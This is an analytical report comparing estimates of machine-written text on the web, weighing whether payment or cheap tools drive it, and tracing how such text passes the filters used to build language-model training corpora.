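Pew estimated that 10% of English pages in Common Crawl were machine-written, and Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8%. The estimates use Common Crawl data from a month apart, and both rely on the detector Open Pangram. Correcting for the detector's errors raises Pew's figure only to 12.6%. Those errors could explain the whole gap only if Open Pangram missed about 72% of machine-written pages, but it missed 27.5% on the benchmarks.

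Much of the gap comes from which pages each team included. The 500-character minimum that Visokay and colleagues set excludes login pages and menus, and only 58% of the captures in the crawls they studied passed it. Pew's account of its method mentions no minimum length. If none of the excluded pages contained machine-written text, 32.8% of the pages that passed would be about 19% of all English captures. (This is rough, because the 58% is an average over all languages and years.)

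The teams may also have defined an English page differently. The 32.8% estimate is for pages on which Common Crawl detected only English, and the estimate for pages with English and another language is 20.2%. It is unclear from Pew's account whether its sample included pages of the second kind. If it did, the comparable figure falls to about 28% of pages with enough text, or 16% of all captures.

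The studies also differ in the text they gave the detector. Visokay and colleagues first extracted the main text of each page. Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which leave out the code but keep menus, cookie notices and footers. Pangram trained Open Pangram on passages of at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. If the software cuts off longer texts at that point, a long menu at the top of a page may leave little room for the article.

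The remaining difference is the cut-off. Pew counted every page that scored at least 0.2, a threshold chosen to match the results of Pangram 3.3. This is lenient. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) classes scores below 0.16 as human, scores from there up to 0.63 as edited, and higher ones as generated, so Pew's threshold includes most edited text. Even so, Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of Pew's early pages, compared with 4.5% of the early English-only pages of Visokay and colleagues. With Pew's cut-off and unextracted text, Open Pangram seems to flag fewer pages of every kind, presumably including machine-written ones. If so, the borrowed sensitivity of 72.5% is too high for Pew, which makes 12.6% too low.

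Visokay and colleagues made a similar comparison, estimating that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures without text extraction. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but all of it is above 10%. Page selection and text extraction together therefore explain roughly 60% to 85% of the gap, and the cut-off is the most likely reason for the rest. The higher figure is more relevant to what future models learn from, because developers also extract the main text and discard very short documents. A login page that lowers Pew's percentage would therefore never enter a training corpus.

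### How firm is the 24%?

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 22.9% to 24.4% of the crawled web was machine-written in August 2026. That narrow range holds only if their statistical model is right. The model estimates the true share together with the detectors' error rates, using the old crawls for specificity and the benchmarks for sensitivity. It also lets both rates shift once, at the start of 2022, since newer language models may write differently and the web has changed.

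The two detectors disagree badly on real webpages. Binoculars caught between 34% and 73% of the machine-written text in the benchmarks, but in the most recent crawls it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. The model therefore treats Binoculars as almost uninformative. Its estimate of Open Pangram's sensitivity plus specificity minus one reaches 0.97 for some groups of English pages. Since specificity can't exceed one, sensitivity must be at least 97% before the shift, and it is about 93% afterwards. In effect, the estimate for English pages is Open Pangram's count with most of the false positives removed.

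The detectors may disagree because Binoculars misses most machine-written webpages, or because Open Pangram flags many pages that people wrote. The evidence mostly favours the first explanation. Binoculars caught only 34% of texts that a person and a model had written together, compared with 94% for Open Pangram. Dolezal and colleagues found that Binoculars also had trouble with text by Anthropic's Claude models, and that its detection rate fell by 11 percentage points when they wrapped the same text in a webpage's code. Pew's check with Pangram 3.3, a better detector, gave totals close to Open Pangram's. But Pangram 3.3 comes from the same company, so an independent detector that works well on ordinary webpages would be a stronger test.

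Visokay and colleagues also refitted their model under 16 other sets of assumptions. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in every version that allowed error rates to shift and the true share to change over time. Without the shift in error rates it was 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let specificity change gradually from crawl to crawl. In this version, false positives accounted for much of the recent rise in flags, and the final share ranged from 9% to 22%. The data could not distinguish this version from the one with a single shift. Doing so would require recent pages known to be written by people, which are hard to collect at scale.

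### Is the share still rising?

According to Graphite, the machine-written share of new articles was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* took this as a sign that AI writing had leveled off. Over nearly the same period, Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of all pages was growing faster than before. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

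A constant flow can go together with a growing stock. Let s be the machine-written share of the stock, a the share among incoming pages, and f the fraction of the stock that new pages replace each year. If the pages that disappear are typical of the stock,

yearly change in s = f × (a − s).

The machine-written share of the crawled web keeps growing as long as the share among incoming pages is higher than the share in the existing stock. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that about 16% of English-only pages were machine-written in January 2025. Suppose half of all incoming pages are machine-written and incoming pages replace a quarter of the stock each year, a rate invented for illustration. The share would then rise by 8.5 percentage points in the first year and about 6.4 in the second, with smaller gains each year after that as it approaches 50%.

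So the stock can keep growing after the flow plateaus, but its growth should slow. Instead, the measured growth sped up, from 6.7 points a year to 10.8 for English-only pages. One possible reason is that Graphite counted only articles. The machine-written share of other new pages, such as product descriptions and company profiles, could have kept climbing after articles levelled off. Site owners may also be having models rewrite old pages, which changes the stock without adding a new article. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet.

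The acceleration could also be an error, given the effect of changing specificity in the pilot, but Pew's separate sample shows it too. Open Pangram flagged 3.8% of Pew's .com pages in the first half of 2024, 5.5% a year later and 9.4% a year after that, so the yearly gain more than doubled. These figures are uncorrected and come from a single detector with a fixed cut-off, so the acceleration doesn't come from the statistical model of Visokay and colleagues. It could still come from Open Pangram if human writing on the web has become more like the text that the detector classifies as machine-written.

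Pew's counts of punctuation don't depend on a detector. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 6.3 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2025 to 11.2 a year later. A list of words that models are known for, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose only from 24.8 to 26.0. Newer models may use more dashes and fewer of those words than older ones, so this is only weak support for a continuing rise in machine-written text.

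### Where the machine-written pages are

The share of machine-written pages varies widely by domain ending. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, compared with 14.6% of .org pages, 6.1% of .edu pages and 5.8% of .gov pages. Part of the difference is because .com has more English pages than the web as a whole. When the team gave each ending the same mix of languages, page lengths and link positions, the estimate fell to 26.4% for .com and rose to 7.0% for .edu and 7.5% for .gov. Pew's figures are lower but follow the same order, at 9.4% for .com, 4.6% for .org and around 1% for .edu and .gov. The last two are close to Open Pangram's false-positive rate, so they are weak evidence of any machine-written text on those domains.

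Machine-written text is also more common on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. They found machine-written text on 27.5% of pages in the lowest-ranked 90% of domains, which include the hair salon and dog-walking service mentioned earlier, and on 11.6% of pages in the few hundred highest-ranked domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. These shares hardly changed when the team adjusted for language, length and domain ending.

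The paper attributes about four-fifths of the growth since December 2021 to the least-linked 99% of domains. Those domains hold 70.5% of the pages, so they would account for most of the growth even if machine-written text had spread evenly across obscure and well-linked sites.

An estimated 17.0% of pages in languages other than English are machine-written, about half the figure for English-only pages, but this estimate is much less certain. Pangram's *Model Card for editlens_Llama-3.2-3B*, the documentation for Open Pangram, lists English as its only language, and Open Pangram's sensitivity on other languages was just 36%. The correction divides by roughly 0.37, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes nearly three points in the result. The benchmark for these languages used models from 2023 and had no French, Spanish or Japanese text. Across reasonable versions of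 the statistical model, the estimate ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%, and the share was always higher for English. The 17.0% figure is an average over many languages and may be far off for any one of them.

An estimated 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words contained machine-written text, about twice the share among shorter pages. The team assumed that the detector was equally sensitive at all lengths, but detectors generally do better on long texts, so the true difference may be smaller. Developers measure training data in tokens, and long pages supply most of them. Machine-written pages could therefore make up more than 24% of a crawl's text before filtering, although a person wrote some of the words on edited pages.

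### What the new text is like

Dolezal and colleagues also asked whether the web's content had changed as machine-written text spread. They chose six common complaints about AI writing, turned each into something measurable, and tested whether it rose or fell with the average AI score of their monthly samples. Two of the correlations were statistically significant:

- Sites became more similar in meaning (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004). The team converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared random pairs.
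- More sites had a positive tone (correlation 0.56, p = 0.0003), according to a classifier trained on tweets.

The other four were not significant. They concerned factual errors, the number of outgoing links, wordiness and uniformity of style. In the team's survey of US adults, 75% agreed that AI content was exposing them to more false information, and 83% agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing.

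These are correlations between monthly averages, and the AI score rose through most of the period. Anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025, such as the mix of sites that the Internet Archive discovered, would correlate with it too. Comparing the two groups of sites directly is more informative. Across all months, sites that Pangram classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted had an average similarity to one another of 0.070, which is 33% higher than the 0.053 for other sites, but both values are tiny on a scale where 1 means identical. Their average score for positive sentiment was 0.70, about twice the 0.34 of other sites. Some of this may reflect who uses the tools. For example, a roofing company wants a cheerful page whether a person or a model writes it, and roofing companies' pages resemble one another anyway.

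The result on factual accuracy is weak evidence that accuracy stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five claims from each page, and 50 people each checked the claims from five articles. They therefore covered at most 250 articles over the whole period, or seven or eight a month, so only a drastic change in the error rate would have stood out from chance. The style measure compares which three-letter sequences two texts share in their first 2,000 characters, so it would probably miss the habits that readers complain about, such as a fondness for lists of three or for sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y".

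## How much of that text is written for money?

A detector can flag a page as machine-written, but it can't show why somebody published it. The best evidence that payment causes such text would come from an experiment in which some writers were paid by the post and others received a flat fee or nothing, and researchers counted how much of it each group produced. Weaker evidence would be a change in what a platform's users post after its pay changes, or a difference between platforms that pay and similar ones that don't. X changed its pay twice in two days in January 2026, which should have made it a good test case.

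### What happened after X stopped paying

On 15 January X barred the InfoFi applications, and on 16 January it announced that it would no longer pay for replies. The Block quoted Bier, X's head of product, blaming InfoFi for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". He predicted that X would improve soon, "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore". If he was right, automated replies should have dropped within days or weeks.

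Testing this would require post counts from the weeks before and after the ban, but X gave none and outside researchers don't appear to have published any. The closest figure is from before the ban. Spirkovski reports in *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* that bots produced 7.75 million crypto posts on 9 January, a spike of 1,224% that he links to InfoFi rewards. If that percentage is the increase over a normal day, a normal day had about 585,000 such posts. But Kaito had been running its scheme for about a year by then, so the existence of rewards can't explain why posting jumped thirteenfold that day. Something else, perhaps a new campaign, must have triggered it.

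Even a sharp fall after the ban would have been hard to interpret. The two changes came a day apart, so either could have caused it. Interest in crypto was also fading. The analytics firm Santiment told The Defiant that social media mentions of cryptocurrency had declined since Bitcoin's price peaked in early October. The OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the harm from InfoFi spam as established, but it is an AI-generated summary with no measurements of spam.

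Bier claimed that people gaming revenue sharing account for about half of reply spam, PPC Land reported. X's staff can see whom the company pays and which accounts reply to one another, so they could plausibly make such an estimate. But Bier didn't define reply spam or describe a method, and he used the number to justify a rule change that X had just announced. His estimate also doesn't show how much of the spam is machine-written, since people who have agreed to reply to one another's posts can easily type short replies like "great point" by hand.

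Kaito admitted that spam persisted after it tightened its rules, but payment could still have been the cause. Rival projects were still paying, so a spammer whom Kaito turned away could post for one of them instead.

X was still finding spammers in July, when it removed the 42,000 chatbot accounts that The News International reported. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X was also using its AI system Grok that month to find accounts in the revenue-sharing programme that solicited engagement. The number of accounts that X removes depends on how hard it looks, so these reports can't show whether spam had gone up or down since January. The operators of most of the chatbot accounts were apparently hoping for money from sponsors, so those accounts aren't examples of unpaid spam.

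### Websites that models mostly write

Websites are easier to compare than posts on X, because anyone can see whether a site carries adverts, sells something or asks for subscriptions. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, used this to study what they call MGT-dominant sites, where a language model produced most or all of the informational prose. ("MGT" stands for machine-generated text.)

The method assesses a whole site from 15 of its pages. It extracts the main text of each page and discards pages that aren't in English, have fewer than 200 tokens, fail a quality filter designed for training data, or mostly repeat other pages on the site. The detector Binoculars scores the remaining pages. A simple classifier then uses the nine values that divide those scores into tenths to classify the site as machine-dominated or not.

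Using several pages per site helps a lot because the detector's mistakes on individual pages tend to be outvoted. He and Govindan ran 30 trials, with different samples, on real sites from a 2014 crawl and on copies of such sites in which a model had written a new body for every page from a short description. With one page per site, the classifier missed up to 15.2% of the machine-dominated sites in nine out of ten trials. With 15 pages, it missed at most 1.5% and wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the human sites. It flagged no more than three of 328 sites on which a model had only polished human text, so this count mostly leaves out AI-edited writing.

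The classifier labelled 7.3% of 117,069 sites from Common Crawl as machine-dominated. He and Govindan dated each site by the earliest capture among its sampled pages, and the machine-dominated share rose from 2.0% of sites dated to the second half of 2022 to 25.0% of those dated to the first half of 2025. It was 20.9% for sites dated to between January and July 2026. That figure covers only new sites, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of all sites in Common Crawl are machine-dominated.

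The fall from 25.0% to 20.9% may only mean that the detector is getting worse. In September 2026 He and Govindan made 67 new sites with Wix's AI site builder, and their classifier missed every one. It also missed all the test sites they made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. They therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. Pangram's detector recognised the new Wix pages, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The most recent group of sites is also small, with only 2,839.

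### How machine-dominated sites earn money

He and Govindan then compared 10,070 machine-dominated sites with 13,851 others. They searched up to three live pages per site for adverts and affiliate links, which earn the owner a commission when a reader clicks and buys something. They also had a language model sort the sites into categories. In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of machine-dominated sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of the others.

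"Financial incentive" here covers any business with something to sell, including a plumber with an appointment form, as well as sites that exist only to show adverts. This makes the result weaker support than it looks for the idea that money drives machine-written text. The numbers of sites in each category are more useful. They combine the Common Crawl sites with others that He and Govindan found through 10,000 how-to searches on Bing.

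| Kind of site | Machine-dominated sites | Comparison sites |
|---|---|---|
| Services, such as plumbers and clinics | 3,578 (35.5%) | 4,021 (29.0%) |
| Editorial, such as blogs and magazines | 2,933 (29.1%) | 3,187 (23.0%) |
| Online shops | 1,429 (14.2%) | 1,346 (9.7%) |
| Affiliate sites | 985 (9.8%) | 882 (6.4%) |
| Online software | 343 (3.4%) | 434 (3.1%) |
| Personal or organisational | 227 (2.3%) | 2,811 (20.3%) |
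| Anything else | 575 (5.7%) | 1,170 (8.4%) |

By far the largest difference is in personal and organisational sites. If these are left out of both columns, services make up 36.4% of each group, and editorial sites make up 29.8% of the machine-dominated group and 28.9% of the other. Affiliate sites and shops are still somewhat more common in the machine-dominated group, by about two percentage points each. So people who run a site for themselves or for a club rarely let a model write all of it, while businesses of most kinds do so at similar rates. There is little sign that living on adverts makes a site more likely to be machine-dominated than selling plumbing does. (The two groups may contain different proportions of sites from Bing, which could shift these shares a little.)

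Machine-dominated sites use Google's AdSense more often than the comparison sites do (16.9% against 12.1%), but fewer of them use one of four more selective or better-paying advertising services (3.7% against 6.3%). They are also less likely to ask readers for a subscription or donation (3.1% against 8.6%) or to use newsletters and similar audience-building tools (2.3% against 7.1%). Both of these gaps appear in every category of site. He and Govindan conclude that machine-dominated sites tend to earn from one-off visits rather than from returning readers. The bulk appliance guides in the earlier example would make their money this way.

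Many of these sites also share an owner. An AdSense account number identifies who receives the advertising income, and 17.3% of machine-dominated sites with such a number shared it with another site in the study, about twice the rate for other sites. The largest group consists of 18 editorial sites on subjects such as recipes, home life and eggs. Each attributes all of its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The sites have between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each, and over 290,000 in total.

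Other owners have taken over abandoned web addresses. About a third of the machine-dominated sites in Bing's results that existed before 2023 had been almost empty or had lain dormant for years, compared with about 6% of other sites. The former address of the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, now hosts generic articles on topics from weather to tattoos. A hobbyist would have little reason to take over an old address, but it may help a site rank in search results.

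He and Govindan found no adverts or affiliate links on 1,506 of the machine-dominated editorial sites. Many look like hobby projects, new sites that don't earn anything yet, or abandoned ones. Some have income that an automated check can't detect. In one group without adverts, all 32 near-identical sites link to customers of SAPE, a Russian network where site owners buy links to improve their search ranking. One of the 32, a site about jewellery and gemstones, also appears among the paper's examples of editorial sites with no clear way of making money.

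### Medium, Quora and Reddit

Comparing whole platforms is another way to look for an effect of payment. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, collected about 2.4 million texts from Medium, Quora and Reddit. They trained a detector on examples from the same platforms, including human texts that a model had polished, so their figures count some AI-edited writing.

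| Platform | What the team counted | Flagged in January 2022 | Highest monthly share | Flagged in the last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Articles | 1.77% | 37.03% (October 2024) | 37.03% (October 2024) |
| Quora | Answers | 2.06% | 38.95% (August 2023) | About 20% (October 2024) |
| Reddit | Comments | 1.31% | About 2.95% | 2.45% (July 2024) |

The paper's summary reports that Quora's machine-generated share rose from 2.06% to 38.95% but omits that it then fell by about half. On Reddit, most flagged comments are probably false positives. The detector flagged about 1.3% of comments before ChatGPT existed, so the true machine-generated share in July 2024 may have been only about 1%.

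Payment is only one possible explanation for this pattern. Medium pays its writers, Quora has shared revenue with some of them, and Reddit comments have mostly earned nothing, but the platforms also differ in many other ways. An article on Medium takes hours to write by hand, so a model saves the author a lot of work, whereas a Reddit comment may take less time to type than to request from a chatbot. Many Reddit communities also have volunteer moderators who delete machine-written comments. Sun and colleagues, who don't use payment to explain their results, suggest that Quora's share rose because the company launched its own chatbot service, Poe, in 2023, and then fell as users found Poe inadequate. On Medium, the highest shares were in technology and software development, whose authors probably know the tools best.

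Changes in pay on these platforms don't show a simple link between payment and machine-generated text either. In September 2023 Reddit began to pay some users for awards that others gave to their posts and comments. The flagged share on Reddit stayed between 1.86% and 2.95% from March 2023 to July 2024, with no visible jump. Medium excluded AI-generated stories from payment in 2024, yet its flagged share in October of that year was the highest in the series. Neither case is a clean test, because few people on Reddit could have earned much and Medium's rule only matters to authors who expect Medium to catch them.

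Sun and colleagues also studied 1,000 Medium authors who had published at least ten articles, including at least one that was flagged. Among those with no more than 1,000 followers, the average author had 54% of their articles flagged, and the share was lower for authors with more followers. Authors with few followers presumably earn very little. They may be publishing in bulk to make up for it, or they may not be writing for money.

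Articles flagged as machine-written averaged 69 likes, and the others averaged 128. If income were proportional to likes, an author would need about two machine-written articles to earn as much as one human-written article would, which is easy when a model writes each in under a minute. Sun and colleagues didn't compare Medium stories that are eligible for payment with free ones, which would be a better test of motive.

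### Paying writers in an experiment

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two randomised trials of how writers use AI under different pay terms. In the first, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people each wrote a product pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half the participants in each trial had an AI assistant and had to use it at least once, and the other half wrote alone. Within each half, some expected a bonus that only the most original texts would receive, and the rest expected a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality.

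To measure diversity, the researchers compared each text with the others in its group, using seven measures of similarity in meaning or style. Among people who used AI in the second trial, those who expected a bonus for originality wrote significantly more varied pitches by six of the seven measures. In the first trial, the difference was mostly in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. Even with the bonus, people who used AI produced less varied texts than people who wrote alone.

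The difference seems to come from how much of the AI's wording people kept. In the second trial, both groups continued to use the assistant, but the typical participant in the quality group had 87% of their final text in common with its suggestions, compared with 67% in the originality group. Jo and Raghavan also found that the originality groups scored slightly lower on technical quality, as graded by a language model.

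So the terms of payment can change how much machine-written text ends up in paid work. The trials can't show whether payment makes people produce such text, because everyone was paid and nobody earned more by writing more. Somebody who posts for money on X benefits from a model mainly because it is fast. Most of that benefit was missing in the trials, because each participant wrote only one text and had to spend at least five minutes on it. In the first trial, the AI users finished only two minutes sooner on average, in 18.6 minutes against 20.6. The two bonuses also differed in more than what they rewarded, since participants competed for one and could all receive the other.

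*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that payment is part of the problem. It focuses mainly on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for money, often to produce data for AI. According to the paper, people who do something because they enjoy it start to see it as work once somebody pays them. As their interest fades, the platform has to pay more and supervise them more closely. Workers then look for the quickest way to finish, which today often means giving the task to a language model. Wikipedia and Reddit, by contrast, get good contributions from people who mostly receive only recognition.

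In the main experiment behind this argument, from 1973, researchers studied preschool children who liked drawing. They promised some of them a reward for drawing, gave others a surprise reward and gave the rest nothing. The children who had expected a reward later spent less of their free time drawing, and their drawings were rated slightly lower. This is evidence that rewards can weaken people's interest in something they already enjoy. It is less relevant to people who fill sites with appliance guides, since they probably never wrote them for pleasure. Payment may bring in new people who want quick money, without weakening the motives of those who were already writing. Santy and colleagues offer no new data that could separate these two effects, and they cite several studies in which higher pay led to better work.

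### Payment or cheap tools?

The opposite view is that machine-written text spread because text became cheap to produce, and that payment had little to do with it. The timing supports this. On Medium, the share of text flagged as machine-written was 10% in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT came out, and 30% by July 2023. There is no sign that Medium or the advertising networks started paying more at the end of 2022.

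The same change is visible within individual sites. He and Govindan examined 34,172 Common Crawl sites that had dated pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of them, the later pages looked clearly more machine-written. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a shift. Sites in Bing's results that had switched to machine-written text also seem to have grown faster. Among sites that had been publishing regularly, the typical machine-dominated site had 2.3 times as many new pages captured by the Internet Archive after ChatGPT's release as before, while the typical other site had 0.7 times as many. Most of these sites' owners presumably had the same kind of income before and after, so the falling cost of writing more likely explains the change.

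But cheap tools can't be the whole explanation, because everyone got them at about the same time and personal sites hardly used them. He and Govindan suggest that the owners of personal sites either don't want to risk their reputation or have no incentive to publish more. Many probably also like writing. The opposite view therefore holds up much better in what it says about small businesses than in its claim that personal sites supply a lot of the machine-written text.

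Payment and cheap tools also produce text together. The dishwasher article needed both, so it makes no sense to credit either with a percentage of it. But researchers can estimate how many machine-dominated sites depend on each kind of income.

**Ordinary selling** is the largest group. Services, shops and online software make up 53% of the machine-dominated sites in the table. Their owners may well publish articles to attract visitors, but their income comes from customers.

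**Advertising and commissions** account for at least 24%. This figure combines the affiliate sites with the 1,427 editorial sites where He and Govindan detected adverts or affiliate links. It would rise to 39% if all the editorial sites with no visible income secretly earned money the same way. The true figure is probably in between, since some of those sites seem to be hobbies.

The available sources don't show what share of the text was written for payment per post. The study covers websites, not posts on X or Facebook. The only estimate for those platforms is Bier's, which concerns spam.

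The remaining 8% are personal and organisational sites and those in the table's last row.

These percentages apply to English-language sites with at least 15 pages of usable prose. Only about 9% of the nearly 1.3 million sites that He and Govindan sampled from Common Crawl met that condition. Small sites, such as a pizza restaurant's with a menu and an "about us" page, were left out, so ordinary selling may be even more common among small sites that use a model. But He and Govindan's how-to searches on Bing probably brought in more editorial sites than a random sample would have.

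Counting text instead of sites could reverse the order. The 18 sites with invented authors make up less than 0.2% of the machine-dominated sites in the table, but they hold over 290,000 posts. The 5,350 sites that sell something would need an average of 54 machine-written pages each to match them. Nobody has published the actual average, so it is quite possible that most machine-written text on the web comes from sites that make their money from advertising, even though most machine-dominated sites do not.

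## How much of it reaches the text that models are trained on?

Machine-written pages can affect a future model only if they get through the developer's filters. Developers seldom publish what share of a finished corpus is machine-written, but some publish their filters, so one can work out whether a typical machine-written page would get through.

### What the rules remove

Olmo 3's pipeline starts with simple rules, which remove about 85% of the documents. The table's removal figures come from Ettinger and colleagues. The last column uses the article on unblocking a dishwasher as an example, and its entries are inferred from the rules, not measured.

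| Rule | Share of all documents removed | Why the dishwasher article would probably pass |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked addresses | 0.9% | The site has an ordinary name and is too new for most lists |
| Very short or very long documents | 40.4% | It has about 1,000 words |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | 22.1% | It consists of normal sentences |
| Repetition within the document | 12.5% | Current models rarely repeat whole lines or phrases |
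| Boilerplate | 2.8% | It loses only lines such as "read more..." |
| Not in English | 2.4% | Its English is standard |
| Too few sentences, or too many odd ones | 3.7% | It has dozens of sentences, and few are full of capitals |

These rules catch broken pages, such as empty pages, lists of product codes or pages that repeat the same keywords. None of them checks who wrote a page. Developers usually keep a rule because models trained on the remaining text do better on benchmarks. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's account of how it built a large public corpus, uses "lower quality" to mean data that lowers a model's performance.

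The rules also miss a lot of bad human writing. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on building a Turkish language model, notes that the rules leave in text that is grammatical but worthless, such as gambling pages and articles written only to rank in search results. A page with a reasonable amount of prose usually passes. About 85% of the English pages with at least 200 tokens that He and Govindan sampled from 2020 to 2026 passed a similar set of rules from an earlier corpus.

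### Duplicates

Ettinger and colleagues then removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining documents, and near copies 23% of what was left after that. To find near copies, the software breaks each document into overlapping sequences of a few tokens and compares the two sets:

similarity = sequences in both documents / sequences in either document

If two pages are about 80% similar or more, the pipeline keeps only the most recently crawled version. Two dishwasher articles that a model wrote separately may give the same advice in the same order, but they share few exact sequences, so both stay. If a site owner has a model correct a few words on an old page, the result is a near copy, and the pipeline keeps the machine-edited version because it is newer.

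Deduplication may even raise the machine-written share. Common Crawl often captures the same page again in later crawls, so the raw data may contain a page from 2015 a dozen times and a page from late 2024 only once or twice. Keeping one copy of each removes mostly older text, which people wrote.

### Quality classifiers

The next step gives each of the remaining 9.7 billion documents a quality score. Ettinger and colleagues used fastText, a small program that turns words into lists of numbers, averages them, and uses the average to calculate how likely a text is to belong to the "good" class. It is fast enough for billions of documents, but it scores texts by their vocabulary and can't check whether the advice in them works.

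The training examples determine what counts as good. The team used four collections of good examples:

- OpenHermes-2.5, which is synthetic data for training assistants
- UltraChat, which consists of synthetic conversations
- WildChat, which consists of people's conversations with ChatGPT
- ELI5, which comes from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

A language model wrote much or all of the first three. The bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text from before 2023, nearly all written by people. A classifier trained on this contrast could learn to give higher scores to text that resembles a chatbot's answers, and so favour machine-generated text. Or it could learn mainly to recognise clear explanations, which both chatbots and helpful people on Reddit write.

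Other developers have made similar choices. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a pipeline with two fastText classifiers, one trained on OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5, and the other on synthetic text and pages that a language model had rated as educational. Training on machine-written text can make a search model favour such text. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), the search model Contriever strongly favoured human-written passages after training on a human-written collection, but favoured machine-written passages after training on a machine-written version of the same collection.

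Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, came closest to testing this directly on quality filters. They took 100,000 pages from FineWeb and had a language model rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Three widely used classifiers then scored both versions for educational value, from 0 to 5. The average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on the classifier behind the FineWeb-Edu corpus, and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 on the other two. It rose in all 26 subject areas that the researchers tested on the FineWeb-Edu classifier. With the usual cut-off of 3, that classifier accepted about 6% of pages that it would have rejected in their original form. (The paper's abstract puts this at about 7%.)

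This result gives a rough value of r, the rate at which machine-written pages enter a corpus relative to human ones. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, of which the FineWeb-Edu subset contains 1.3 trillion, or about 9%. If 9% of the sampled pages passed before the rewriting and all of these still passed afterwards, another 6% would bring the pass rate to 15%, and r for this one filter would be about 1.7.

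That number applies to rewritten pages, and a content farm's articles may do better or worse. The experiment also can't separate the effect of authorship from that of style, because the model used only one style and no people rewrote the pages in it. Part of the gain may come from tidier openings, since the classifiers read only the first 512 tokens.

Some of the bias seems to come from the language models that label the training examples. Human annotators scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B did with the same instructions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages is probably smaller. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports a related bias, in which two Llama models acting as judges strongly preferred machine-written summaries to human ones.

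The FineWeb-Edu classifier doesn't penalise machine-written text as such. In *It's All Training* (2026), the classifier scored 100 documents from each of six corpora, and an entirely synthetic corpus had the highest average, 2.23. But its developers generated that corpus specifically for training, so the result is weak evidence about text from content farms.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed machine-generated documents through several public pipelines and found that the filters select by format and don't check whether the content is correct. Documents with serious errors can pass about as easily as sound ones if they look normal.

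### Weighting topics and repeating good pages

The classifier's score affects whether a document stays in the training data and how often it appears there. Olmo 3's pipeline sorts pages into 24 topics, then drops the lowest-scoring pages in each and repeats the best. In tests, models of 1 billion parameters trained on this mix predicted benchmark answers better than models trained on only the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of pages. If the score does favour text that resembles a chatbot's, repetition further increases that text's share of the training data.

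A separate procedure sets the weight of each topic. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures and calculated which mixture should give the best benchmark results. That mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software than the crawl does. This probably works against the dishwasher article, which would compete with other pages about homes and hobbies for a smaller share of the corpus. It could favour machine-written programming tutorials. On Medium, technology and software development had the highest machine-written shares.

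### From 24% of pages to a share of tokens

Turning the 24% of crawled pages that Visokay and colleagues estimate into a share of training tokens requires an r with three factors:

r = relative survival × relative repetition × relative length

Each factor compares the average machine-written page with the average human one. The example uses 10,000 pages from the crawl, of which 2,400 are machine-written and 7,600 are human. In all three cases below, the filters keep 10% of the human pages, or 760. Each is included once, at 800 tokens a page, which makes 608,000 human tokens. Every rate in the table is an assumption.

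| | Filters work against machine text | Filters are neutral | Filters favour machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written pages kept | 5% (120) | 10% (240) | 15% (360) |
| Average copies of each | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Tokens per page | 800 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Machine-written tokens | 48,000 | 192,000 | 720,000 |
| r | 0.25 | 1 | 3.75 |
| **Share of web tokens** | **7%** | **24%** | **54%** |

The same crawl can therefore produce a corpus that is 7% or 54% machine-written, even though no single factor differs by more than two to one. If web text makes up 76% of the training mix, as it does for Olmo 3, and the academic papers, code and other sources contain no machine-written text, about 6%, 18% or 41% of the whole mix would be machine-written.

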